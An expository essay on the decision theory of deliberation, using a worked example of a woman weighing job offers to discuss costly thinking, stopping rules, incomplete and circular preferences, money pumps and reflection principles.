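Ergin and Sarver let the options include lotteries. Their main axiom is *aversion to contingent planning*, which they illustrate with an example involving two restaurants. One serves tuna and salmon, the other filet mignon and ribeye, and a coin toss will decide where a person eats. She can either state in advance what she would order at each restaurant, or wait for the toss and then order. If working out her tastes takes effort, she would rather wait, because planning ahead means thinking about a meal she may never be offered.

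Suppose that thinking about either menu costs 1 and improves the meal she orders from it by 1.5. After the toss, she thinks about the right menu and is 0.5 better off. Before the toss, thinking about one menu costs 1 and improves her meal only half the time, for an average gain of 0.75, so she does better not to think at all. In symbols, the axiom is

if X ≽ Y, then X ≽ *α*X + (1 − *α*)Y,

where the last expression stands for the set of complete plans she could make when she will face X with probability *α* and Y otherwise. Marta has this aversion if she refuses to compare the jobs until both employers have confirmed their offers in writing. The behaviour is not conclusive evidence of a cost, since, as de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, observe, it could also express a wish to have uncertainty resolved early.

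Another of Ergin and Sarver's axioms excludes thinking that simply makes a person more optimistic. In their formula, the value she would give each option after thinking, averaged over the conclusions she might reach, equals the value she gives it now. This is close to Skyrms's condition M.

### Inferring the cost from choices

Nobody can observe the cost of Marta's thinking directly, but de Oliveira and colleagues show how to infer it from what she would pay for different menus. For each menu, they subtract what it is actually worth to her from the value she would get from it if she had done the thinking for free. The largest difference over all menus is the cost.

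In the example with the archive, {A, B} would be worth 7.5 to Marta if thinking were free, but she values it at 5, so the thinking costs at least 2.5. {A, B, C} would be worth 10, but she values it at 7, so the cost is at least 3. No other menu gives a larger difference, and 3 is the cost we assumed. The method requires very many menus and a person who values them consistently, which is hard to achieve outside a laboratory.

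de Oliveira and Mensch (2025), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, narrow down the form the cost can take. One of their two axioms is a weaker version of Kreps's rule about useless additions. If two menus are each worth no more than the options they share, then combining them must add nothing either. Marta's ranking breaks even this rule, because {A, B} and {A, C} are each worth no more than {A}, but {A, B, C} is worth more.

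The other axiom requires that for every menu there is a single option she likes exactly as much as the menu itself, and that adding this option to the menu changes nothing. If the month cost 1, {A, B} would be worth 6.5, and a job worth 9 to her in one state and 4 in the other would meet the condition.

De Oliveira and Mensch prove that the two axioms hold together exactly when the cost is the average of a number attached to each belief a person might end up with, and this number varies smoothly enough. With two states, this smoothness condition means that the cost has no kink at the starting belief. A flat fee for a month's thought has such a kink, which is why Marta breaks the rule. The rule would be more plausible if she could buy a small amount of thought for a very small fee.

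### Disliking the choice itself

In Ergin and Sarver's model, a person never prefers a smaller menu, since she can ignore the extra options. But many people do seem to prefer smaller menus. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, imagines a customer choosing between phone companies that offer 3, 6 and 40 plans. She prefers the company with 6 plans to the one with 3 because she is more likely to find a plan that suits her, and to the one with 40 because she dreads comparing that many.

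Ortoleva separates her actual ranking of menus, ≻, from the ranking she would have if thinking were free, ≻\*. He defines *thinking aversion* by the condition

if {*x*} ≻\* X, then {*x*} ≻ X.

A single option requires no thought, so if she would prefer it to a menu even when thinking is free, having to think about the menu can only strengthen that preference. A menu is then worth what it would be worth with free thinking, minus a thinking cost that depends on the menu. Ortoleva attaches this cost to the menu itself, so the chooser can't avoid it by deciding not to think. At a cost of 3, {A, B} is worth 4.5 to her, so she would pay up to 0.5 to have the publisher withdraw its offer. In Ergin and Sarver's model, she would be indifferent.

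Ortoleva reports an experiment by Salgado in which people could choose from 50 lotteries or have a computer first narrow them to 5 at random. With 50 lotteries, 48% of people used the computer, and with 25, 32% did. The results were about the same whether or not people knew they would later learn which lottery had been best, so fear of regret is probably not the main explanation. But anyone who wanted a shorter list could have considered the first five lotteries and skipped the rest. Those who used the computer either overlooked this or found it hard to leave options unexamined. In the second case, a long menu does make choosing harder for them, and they can't avoid this simply by deciding to ignore some of the options.

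The burden of thinking longer could come from searching through the options or from working out what one wants. Marta has only two job offers to search through, so her burden would come almost entirely from working out what she wants. If she finds that distressing enough, she can coherently prefer the school job to D, even though D would get her the better job.

### When to stop thinking

So far Marta's period of thought has been fixed at one month. Suppose instead that she can stop after any hour. Each hour of thought raises the expected value of her choice, first by 2, then by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, halving each time. Each hour also subtracts 0.4 from her net gain.

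| Hours of thought | Gain from the last hour | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.6 | 2.15 |

She should stop after three hours, because the fourth adds 0.25 and costs 0.4.

Comparing only the next hour's gain with its cost works here because the gains keep shrinking. If a later hour could bring a larger gain than an earlier one, this method can fail, and she has to compare whole plans instead. Suppose the first hour is a train journey that teaches her nothing and the second is a visit to the publisher worth 2. The first hour alone is a net loss of 0.4, but the two hours together bring a net gain of 1.2.

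The best plan also depends on what she learns along the way. Suppose the school is still worth 5 and one more hour would settle whether the publisher suits her. If she is already 95% sure that it does, signing now is worth 9.5 and settling the matter first is worth 9.75, a gain of 0.25, which is too small to justify the hour. If she is 60% sure, the values are 6 and 8, a gain of 2, and she should keep thinking. The deliberation that defines D is therefore better specified by a rule for when to stop than by a fixed number of hours.

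For some people, the only limit on thinking is time. Ergin and Sarver treat this as a special case, in which the person chooses the most useful way of thinking that fits the time available. If Marta needs a month and has one, {A, B} is worth the full 7.5, but it may be worth only 5 if the school wants an answer by midnight.

### When thinking is free and always helps

If Marta instead loses nothing by thinking for another hour, her total gain after *n* hours is 4 − 4/2ⁿ, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. Stopping an hour later is therefore always better. But if she never stops, both offers lapse and she has no job, which is worse than stopping after any number of hours.

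Her preferences between stopping times are complete and transitive, but no stopping time is best, so D has no definite meaning if the stated deliberation is "as long as thinking still helps". If she decides each hour by asking whether another hour would improve her choice, she will answer yes every time and end up with the worst result.

Predicting her own behaviour doesn't solve the problem. If she expects to stop at some later hour, she should keep thinking now, since the later choice will be better. If she expects never to stop, she should choose now. Even if she plans for each hour whether she would stop if she were still thinking, she won't have reason to follow the plan at every hour. If the plan has a last stopping hour, then an hour after it she would expect never to stop, so she should stop then, contrary to the plan. If the plan has no stopping hours, she should stop anyway. If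 there is always a later stopping hour, she should keep thinking at each one, because a later choice would be better.

The philosopher John Pollock raised the same difficulty with a wine that keeps improving for as long as its immortal owner leaves it unopened. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, mentions that one could either drop the requirement to choose the best option when there isn't one, or keep it and accept that every choice falls short. Dropping it seems more sensible, because stopping after an hour and stopping after a year both violate the requirement, so it doesn't help Marta choose between them. She could instead stop once she is within 0.01 of the limit, which happens after nine hours.

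Even a tiny downside to thinking longer also solves the problem. If each hour loses her 0.001, the eleventh hour is still worth having and the twelfth isn't, so she should stop after eleven. Because people age and offers expire, thinking longer rarely has no downside. When people do postpone endlessly, it is more likely because they ignore what they lose by waiting.

### Deciding how long to decide

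The stopping rule assumed that Marta knew how much each hour would help. She doesn't, but she could spend time estimating it. She could also think about how long to spend on the estimate, then about how long to spend on that decision, and so on. If she must settle each question by first thinking about another, she can never begin.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) examines whether this regress undermines the idea of weighing the effort and expense of thought. In one of his examples, a person can take $100, or a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number she is given determines which choice is better, but she can't see which it is. Her options should therefore include ways of finding out, such as using a calculator. She may be unsure how well those would work, so her options should also include ways of choosing among them,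 such as buying a book of algorithms.

Lipman asks whether this expansion ever ends. He looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options that already contains every available way of reducing her uncertainty about those same options. All the finite levels together are generally not enough, because a procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, and so belong to no finite level. But Lipman proves that continuing the construction beyond the finite levels does reach a fixed point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can address. These levels are steps a theorist takes to describe her situation completely, and she doesn't have to go through them herself.

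Lipman argues that at the fixed point we can only assume that she takes the option that seems best to her, since nothing would explain her taking another. So we can consistently describe someone as limited in her reasoning and as choosing the way to reason that seems best to her. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes her impressions as given, however mistaken they are. If Marta feels that a minute's thought is plenty, she counts as choosing optimally given that feeling, but Lipman's result gives her no way to check whether the feeling is right.

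Ergin and Sarver reply that their formula only summarises a person's choices. If her ranking of menus satisfies their axioms, she behaves as if she had solved the problem of how much to think, even if she couldn't actually solve it. This is a good defence of an economic model, but it doesn't help someone decide how long to think.

Thorstad doubts that infinite hierarchies have much to do with the problems people face, since each level is harder to solve than the one below and soon adds little benefit. He also reports that Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, found that his own version of the regress has a solution only if the person's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the facts are; such deliberation would be no use to Marta.

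A more familiar proposal, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is for the agent to stop deliberating at some level and settle for a choice that is good enough. Thorstad objects that the agent would still have to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and could deliberate about those decisions too. The agent also has no guarantee that acting without further thought will turn out well enough.

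Thorstad instead judges each level separately, so whether Marta signs the better contract is a separate question from whether three hours was a sensible amount of thought. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Their answer is mistaken, but letting quick reasoning run unless something seems wrong may still be a good policy, because checking everything would take too much effort.

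On this view, it is rational for Marta to think for three hours if doing so has at least as much expected utility as any other way of deliberating. She doesn't also need to have proved that it does, or to have chosen well the method she used to settle on three hours. This removes the demand that started the regress, though she may still worry that three hours is the wrong amount.

In the stopping table, stopping after two hours leaves her 0.1 worse off than stopping after three, and stopping after four leaves her 0.15 worse off. Spending an extra hour to find the ideal number would lose her 0.4, so it isn't worth it if she is already choosing between two, three and four. If she were about to sign without thinking at all, she would be giving up 2.3, so it would be well worth spending a few minutes deciding whether to think.

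## Unranked options and circular preferences

In every calculation so far, Marta could give each job a number tonight, even when the numbers were equal. Many people who ask for time to think can't do this, either because they can't rank their options at all or because their rankings are circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Telling an unranked pair from a tie

Suppose Marta no longer leans towards the school. The school offers long summers and colleagues she knows, the publisher offers more money and a new city, and she has no settled view about how to weigh these against each other. She prefers neither job, but she may not be indifferent either. We can test this by adding a one-off bonus of €20 to the publisher's offer, B, and calling the improved offer B+. Marta prefers B+ to B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would also have to prefer B+ to A, because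 A would be exactly as good to her as B. If she still has no preference between A and B+, then A and B are *unranked*, and her preferences are *incomplete*.

*Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) applies this test to the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. In an example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, you can save either your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. The counselling makes saving your father slightly better than it would otherwise be, but it would be strange to treat it as a tie-breaker.

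When Marta rated both jobs at 5, a difference of €20 would have settled her choice. She knew what she cared about but lacked a fact about the publisher. In this case, she could know every fact and still be unable to choose.

Incomplete preferences seem to be common. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) found that about 40% of people ranking gambles expressed them, though not often. People with precise and imprecise beliefs about the odds did so about equally, which suggests that the cause is more often imprecise tastes than imprecise beliefs. Indirect evidence pointed to incompleteness in up to 98% of participants. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) likewise found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain.

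### When D is better on every utility function

A single utility function can't represent Marta now, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. We can instead represent her with a set of utility functions, one for each consistent way of filling the gaps in her ranking. She prefers X to Y if X is higher under every function, and the two are unranked if X is higher under some functions and Y under others. *Why not subagents* illustrates this with two people who jointly hold one pizza and can each veto any trade.

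Suppose two functions are enough to represent Marta's preferences. A month's thought has a 0.6 probability of settling the matter. If it does, one job will turn out better by 4 on both functions, and each job is equally likely to be the better one. If it doesn't, she will take the publisher's job, which is worse than the school job by 2 on the first function and better by 2 on the second.

| Result of the month | Probability | D delivers | D minus A, first function | D minus A, second function |
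|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school is better by 4 | 0.3 | A | 0 | 0 |
| The publisher is better by 4 | 0.3 | B | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing is settled | 0.4 | B | −2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both functions rank D above A, the school. They also rank it above B, the publisher, by 1.2, because D differs from B only when the school turns out better. But A and B remain unranked tonight, because the first function puts A ahead by 0.8 and the second puts B ahead by 0.8. Marta can therefore consistently prefer D to each job even though she can't say which job she prefers.

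If thought has only a 0.2 probability of settling the matter, the difference between D and A is −1.2 on the first function and 2.0 on the second, so D and A are unranked. D still beats B by 0.4. In general, if thought settles the matter with probability *p*, D is ahead of A on the first function by 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

The threshold depends on what Marta does if she remains undecided. If she would fall back on the school, D beats the school at any positive *p* but needs *p* above one half to beat the publisher. If she would toss a coin, the toss gives her the job each function ranks lower only half the time, and D beats both jobs once *p* exceeds one third. So if deliberation might end without a verdict, we must state a default before we can say whether D is worth having.

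### Sharing a later self's lack of preference

If Marta would reach a preference by the end of the month, D gives her what her better-informed self prefers. If she wouldn't, her better-informed self has no preference, and it is less clear what she should conclude from that tonight. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises this problem with two closed boxes. In Marta's case, a friend tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes each contract goes into, then adds €20 to the right-hand one. Marta must choose an envelope without seeing inside.

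| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right envelope | A + €20 | B + €20 |
| Left envelope | B | A |

If she could look inside the two envelopes, she would find either the school's contract with €20 in one and the publisher's contract in the other, or the publisher's contract with €20 in one and the school's in the other. She knows that she would have no preference in either case, so it seems she may defer to her fully informed self and take either envelope. Hare calls the theory based on this thought *deferentialism*. Bales and colleagues defend the same conclusion with a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an option is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than any alternative's.

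Hare also gives two arguments for the other side, and leans towards it. First, the €20 is a reason to prefer the right envelope, and Marta knows of no reason to prefer the left. Second, both envelopes give her an even chance of each job, but the right one also gives her €20. Hare's rival theory, *prospectism*, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some consistent way of completing her preferences. Every such completion favours the right envelope.

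Bales and colleagues object to counting the €20 separately. They imagine a man whose house has burnt down and who must choose between two boxes from a charity, whose contents depend on a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the left box contains a voucher for a casual clothes shop, the right box contains a voucher for a suit shop, and both boxes also contain a suit. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. The right box contains an extra dollar either way. He would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to any other combination, and only the left box can contain it. He should therefore take the left box, even though each item except the dollar is equally likely to be in either. The example shows that it can be a mistake to add up reasons item by item, but Marta's envelopes have no special combination that would make up for the missing €20.

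*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) criticizes the argument from deference. Suppose Marta already has the school job and can choose between a ticket that pays €20 on heads and one that pays €20 on tails. She knows that she will not be indifferent between the tickets once she sees the coin. But she should be indifferent now, so she can't adopt every attitude she knows she will have. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and each bet wins €10 if she is right and loses €100 if she is wrong. She is certain to prefer one of the bets to not betting once she sees the coin, but she should not bet now.

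Francis and Gustafsson accept that she may defer when she knows which gamble her informed self will prefer. They deny that she may also defer to her informed self's lack of preference, at least without an explanation of why that attitude is special. Their objection therefore doesn't undermine D's main attraction, which is that it follows the informed self's preference when there is one.

Francis and Gustafsson also give an argument for the right envelope. If Marta could have the school job on heads and no job on tails, she wouldn't care if we swapped heads and tails. The same goes for the publisher's job and no job. They prove that this indifference carries over to the two jobs, provided her preferences are transitive and she ignores any state in which her options give the same result. So she should be indifferent between the left envelope and one with its contents swapped. The right envelope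 is the swapped one with €20 added, so she should prefer it. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for judging such gambles by the probabilities of their outcomes.

But Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes an awkward consequence of judging by chances. Suppose Marta can pay €2.50 for the right envelope, or roll a die and get the left envelope free on a one and the right envelope free on any other number. Paying gives her an even chance of each job plus €17.50. Rolling gives her the same chances of the jobs plus an average of €16.67, so prospectism requires her to pay. Yet five times in six the die would give her the same envelope for nothing, and otherwise it would give her a job she doesn't rank below the one she would have paid for. Doody shows that principles which only compare results within the same state of the coin and die still require her to pay if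 her preferences are transitive. Anyone who thinks she may roll the die therefore has to give up one of these principles or transitivity.

The dispute affects D when a settled verdict is unlikely. At *p* = 0.2, the two utility functions left D and the school unranked. But D never gives Marta a job she would rank below the school, and one time in ten it gives her a job she would rank above the school. Bales and colleagues suggest a stronger version of their principle that would require her to choose D in this case, however small the chance of a settled verdict.

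Francis and Gustafsson show that such a rule leads to cycles. Let A+ be the school job with €20, and suppose that it too is unranked with B. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and their results are unranked in the other two states. The rule therefore ranks G1 above G2, and by the same reasoning G2 above G3 and G3 above G1. This circular ranking seems a good reason to keep the requirement that the functions agree on the averages, and to accept that D and a job may be unranked when thinking rarely settles anything.

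Under that requirement, D can surprisingly beat the school even though Marta prefers neither of its possible jobs to the school. Suppose the month would lead her to the publisher or to the archive with equal chances. One function puts the publisher 4 above the school and the archive 2 below it, and the other reverses these numbers. D then beats the school by an average of 1 on each function. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* gives a similar example, in which Mira flips a coin to decide whether she trades two marbles for four matchsticks or two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman shows that forbidding a preference for this game conflicts with a standard principle about combining gambles, given that Mira values both goods linearly and is neutral about risk, though he initially finds the preference bizarre because she wants neither trade.

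Francis and Gustafsson use a choice between two pay packages to make such preferences look more reasonable. One package offers $160,000 and 35 days' holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person who values money and holidays linearly would sensibly prefer the fixed package, even if she can't rank it against either possible outcome of the gamble. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, instead treat a related conflict as evidence that no outcomes are truly incomparable.

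### Putting off a choice because one is undecided

If Marta signs with the school, an observer who assumes complete preferences will conclude that she likes it at least as much as the publisher. But if her preferences are incomplete, she may have signed only because she had to sign something. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, looks for behaviour that would reveal such indecision, such as paying to postpone a choice, which seems pointless for someone who has a firm preference or is indifferent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone choices between lotteries at a small cost, and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete.

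This evidence isn't decisive. Their subjects made postponed choices a week later, so someone with complete preferences who expected to learn more about her tastes could also have paid to postpone, as in Kreps's theory of menus. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) removes the week's delay. Its subjects faced 75 decision problems and could answer "I'm not choosing now" at a cost, but they had to choose at the end of the session if the experimenters drew that problem for payment. Even without the delay, *Indecisiveness, undesirability and overload* points out, people may defer because they dislike all the options or because there are too many. Marta has two offers and would be content with either, so indecision is the most likely explanation in her case.

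Letting people put off a choice may also make the choices they do make more informative. Nielsen and Rigotti found more inconsistencies and reversals when they forced people to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that choices were generally more consistent when people could pay a little to defer.

*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) treats being unsure what to choose as an intrinsic reason to defer, because the uncertainty concerns only the person's attitudes to the options in front of her. Expecting better information tomorrow is a different sort of reason. Marta might put off choosing only because she doesn't feel entitled to choose yet. But if she expects to feel the same in a month, waiting will not help her.

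*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies people who keep their options open whenever they are in doubt. Under standard assumptions about menus, anyone who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must value flexibility everywhere. She therefore can't also ask the publisher to withdraw its offer because she fears being flattered into accepting it over lunch. The rule seems too simple, since a person can be undecided about jobs and still be quite certain that she is weak to flattery.

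*Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* models the opposite case, in which a person expects to remain undecided and dislikes choosing between options she can't rank. She may prefer to have one option fixed in advance. So Marta's indecision supports D only to the extent that she expects thinking to end it. If *p* is close to zero, she would spend an uncomfortable month with both offers open and then get the default.

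### Losing by a series of permissible choices

Incomplete preferences can also cause trouble over several choices. Suppose Marta holds B+, the publisher's job with the bonus, and a recruiter offers to swap it for the school job. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap the school job for B, the publisher's job without the bonus, and again she may accept. If she makes both swaps, she loses €20, though each seemed permissible. If she would then pay to upgrade from B to B+, the recruiter can start again. A series of trades that exploits someone in this way is a *money pump*.

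Marta can avoid the loss by remembering that she gave up B+ and refusing to end with anything worse. Or she can refuse every swap unless all her utility functions favour it, as the two pizza owners do, though she then sticks with whatever she held first. Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar* that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. But a rule that works for one choice may not work for a series of choices. Peterson (2015) shows in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* that prospectism permits a series of choices that a person knows in advance will lead to a sure loss.

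### A cycle with D on top

Suppose Marta compares the school (A), the publisher (B) and the archive (C) two at a time. She prefers A to B for the colleagues, B to C for the pay, and C to A for the quiet. She also prefers D to all three.

While Marta can still choose D, the month of thought, her circular preferences do no harm. She prefers D to each job, so she refuses any job the recruiter offers in its place. Then all three employers demand an answer tonight, which rules out D, and she provisionally accepts the school. The recruiter charges €50 a swap, and three swaps, each to a job she prefers to the one she holds, bring her back to the school with €150 less. Her ranking of the jobs hasn't changed. D protected her only because she preferred it to every job she was offered in exchange.

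*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this pump works only on someone who treats each choice as her last. Marta could look ahead, see where the swaps lead and keep the school. Francis and Gustafsson cite a pump by Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz that also catches people who look ahead. Suppose Marta has the school job, and the recruiter announces three offers in order:

1. She can pay €50 to keep the school and end the negotiation.
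2. If she declines, she can swap the school for the publisher and end it there.
3. If she declines that too, she can swap the school for the archive or keep it.

Marta reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the archive, since she prefers it to the school. At the offer before that, she would therefore be choosing between the publisher and the archive, and would take the publisher. So tonight she is choosing between the school for €50 and the publisher. If having the school rather than the publisher is worth more than €50 to her, she pays, although she could have kept the school for nothing by declining all three offers. She could avoid paying by firmly resolving to decline them, but she would have to stick to that resolution at the last offer, when she would rather have the archive.

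We can't use the earlier calculations to judge whether it is reasonable for Marta to put D on top, because no utility function can give the three jobs numbers that match a cycle. But she might take the cycle as a sign that she has made a mistake. Suppose exactly one of her three comparisons is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and a month's thought would reveal which. Correcting A over B makes the order B, C, A. Correcting B over C makes it C, A, B, and correcting C over A makes it A, B, C. If the best job is worth 2, the next 1 and the last 0, each job has an expected value of 1 tonight, and D is worth 2.

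On this account, D is coherent, but Marta's preferences between the jobs have changed. She now values them equally, so she has no reason to pay the recruiter for a swap, even after D is withdrawn. If she ranks D first because she distrusts her comparisons, she shouldn't keep paying to act on them, and if she does, she probably wants D for some other reason.

### Whether to expect a verdict without cycles

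Gustafsson uses pumps of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. He considers the pumps compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence but weaker for continuity. Independence is the principle about combining gambles that Lederman relies on, and continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. So there is more reason to expect the month of thought to remove a cycle than to produce a ranking of every pair of jobs.

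*There are no coherence theorems* disputes how much such arguments establish. The standard theorems of expected utility theory show that anyone who satisfies certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that anyone will satisfy them. Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill that gap, but they rely on substantive assumptions, such as that agents ignore what they have already turned down. The essay also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires people to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it, which is common in AI safety. Even if circular preferences are irrational, an agent that never meets anyone like the recruiter may face little pressure to remove them.

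Marta has some reason to expect a month of thought to remove her circular preferences, because she would probably notice that she had paid €150 for nothing. But noticing this doesn't force her to revise a comparison. She might review the colleagues, the pay and the quiet, find each comparison as convincing as before, and decide to avoid recruiters instead. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in its choice data, and notes that a theory of incomplete preferences with cycles is coherent in principle. So longer deliberation could leave her with both unranked options and circular preferences.

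She has a better reason to want a verdict without a cycle at the top. If she ends the month preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, she will prefer another job to whichever one she picks, and D will need a default just as it did when nothing was settled. A cycle further down would matter less, because if she came to prefer a fourth job to all three, she could take it without sorting out the others.

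Each of the three corrections removes the cycle, but each puts a different job first, so wanting to be consistent gives her no reason to pick one over another. To choose, she has to learn something about the jobs or about what matters to her.

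## Deliberation that changes values instead of revealing them

A month of thought might change what matters to Marta instead of teaching her what already does. Suppose she rates the school job, A, at 5 and the publisher's job, B, at 3, and the month she has planned includes reading a famous editor's memoir. Several of her friends have read it, and all of them came away longing to work in publishing. Marta is sure it would affect her the same way. After reading it, she would rate B at 9 and A still at 5, so she would sign with the publisher.

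D is now certain to give her the publisher's job, so she can't consistently value that job at 9 when it comes through D and at 3 when she signs for it tonight. She would be doing this if she rated D at 9 because it will get her a job she will rate at 9. She would then have D at 9, the school at 5 and the publisher at 3, which is the ranking that started the puzzle.

If she stands by her present values, D leads to a job worth 3, and she should take the school and leave the memoir unread. If she thinks the memoir would show her something true about the work, she has undervalued the publisher's job, which is already worth 9, and should sign with the publisher tonight. If she is unsure and gives a probability of *r* to the later rating being an insight, the publisher's job and D are both worth 9*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 + 6*r* tonight. She should then sign with the publisher if *r* is above one third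 and with the school if it is below, so D is never better than both of the jobs she could take tonight.

### The condition of trust

Marta has violated a condition that anyone who trusts a deliberation should meet. The present value of an option should equal the present expectation of its later value:

V₀(X) = E[V₁(X)].

This is the reflection principle that London and Mohseni's theorem assumed.

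As with probabilities, meeting the condition on average is not enough. Suppose the memoir is equally likely to lower Marta's rating of the publisher's job to −3 or raise it to 9. Her expected later rating is 3, the same as her present one. If the later ratings would be accurate, D gives her either a job worth 9 or the school, worth 5, for an average of 7. But if the memoir's effect depends only on her mood when she reads it, the job is worth 3 whatever she comes to think of it. D is then worth 4, the average of 3 and 5, so she would do better to take the school, which is worth 5.

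Marta can therefore trust her later ratings only if she meets the counterpart of Skyrms's condition M, which requires that, supposing she will rate a job at *x*, she now considers it worth *x*. She meets this condition if the memoir would inform her, but not if her ratings would only reflect her mood when she read it.

### When the verdict is foreseen

The memoir example also suggests a general test. D differs from the school job only when the verdict is for the publisher. Its advantage over the school is therefore the probability of that verdict, *p*, multiplied by how much better the publisher's job would then be:

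V(D) − V(A) = *p* × [V(B | verdict for B) − V(A | verdict for B)].

If Marta is certain that she would pick the school, *p* is 0 and D is worth what the school is worth. So someone who is certain that she would pick A cannot coherently prefer D to A. This holds even if she doesn't know what she will learn. Thinking might show that the school job is worth 4 or 6, but if she would pick it in both cases, she gets an average of 5, which is what it is worth tonight. Likewise, if she is certain that she would pick the publisher, she can prefer D to the school only if she already prefers the publisher to the school.

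The formula assumes that deliberation affects only which job she gets. But Marta might enjoy the month, or expect to have fewer doubts in a bad week at the school if she had once considered the alternative properly. She would then value the process, and could coherently prefer D even if she knew how it would end.

A change in her tastes could also be a benefit. Suppose reading the memoir would make her enjoy the work every day for years, so that by her present values the publisher's job is worth 8 if she has read the memoir and 3 if she hasn't. D is then worth 8, which is more than either job on its own. But she could get the same benefit by signing with the publisher tonight and reading the memoir afterwards. She wants the memoir's effect on her working life, and the verdict adds nothing to that.

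The formula is useful even when the verdict isn't quite certain. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 5% chance that she would pick the publisher, but would give up 1 to have D instead of the school. She must then expect the publisher's job to be better than the school's by at least 20 if she did pick the publisher. If the difference were only 5, as when a suitable job there was worth 10 and the school 5, D would gain her 0.25. People who say they know what they will decide but insist on a month to think are probably less certain than they claim, or want the month for its own sake.

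### Reflection for beliefs and for desires

Philosophers have mostly studied conditions of this kind for beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed what Skyrms calls condition M, under the name *Reflection*, as a requirement on every rational person. With P₁ for her present probabilities and P₂ for her later ones, it requires for any claim C that

P₁(C | P₂(C) = *x*) = *x*.

In the blog post *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz explains when this is reasonable. If you will believe tomorrow that the earth is flat because you will respond sensibly to evidence, then that evidence exists, which is a reason to hold the belief today. But if you will believe it only because somebody is going to hit you on the head, you have no such reason.

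Van Fraassen (1995) said most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the sirens, but ordinary forgetting is enough to create a problem for his Reflection principle. Marta knows she had soup for dinner tonight. In a year she will have forgotten, and will judge how likely it is from how often she eats soup, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) therefore limits the principle to people who are certain they will conditionalise on true evidence. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) keeps van Fraassen's principle for learning and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting.

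Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applies the idea to desires and arrives at the averaged condition of trust. He imagines a customer who will get orange juice from a stand in two days unless he changes the order. Today he would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to switch back. If he makes both changes, he gets the juice anyway and loses 20 cents. Arntzenius admits that the customer could foresee this and keep his money, but still finds the foreseen reversal deeply worrying.

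This principle allows tastes to change. Someone who likes bananas today and knows that he will like oranges tomorrow can already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. He violates it only if he wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning he will want an orange instead. Marta and the later self who has read the memoir disagree in this way, because both rate the same years in the same two jobs.

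Ratings made at different times may have no common scale, in which case comparing a later 9 with a present 3 is meaningless. Arntzenius takes no side on this and asks only that some permissible choice of scales makes the ratings match. If Marta's ratings had gone from 5 and 3 to 10 and 6 over the month, halving the later numbers would make them match. But the memoir reverses her ranking of the jobs, and no change of scale can undo that.

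Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle for his own argument, one that forbids violations that result only from learning new evidence. Suppose a friend began with Marta's beliefs and utilities and has since learned more, but can tell her only what to do. She should surely take the friend's advice. A later self who differs from her only by having more information deserves the same trust. This is a good argument for trusting the Marta who has visited the publisher's office and done her sums. It doesn't extend to the Marta who has read the memoir, because she may no longer share the present Marta's utilities.

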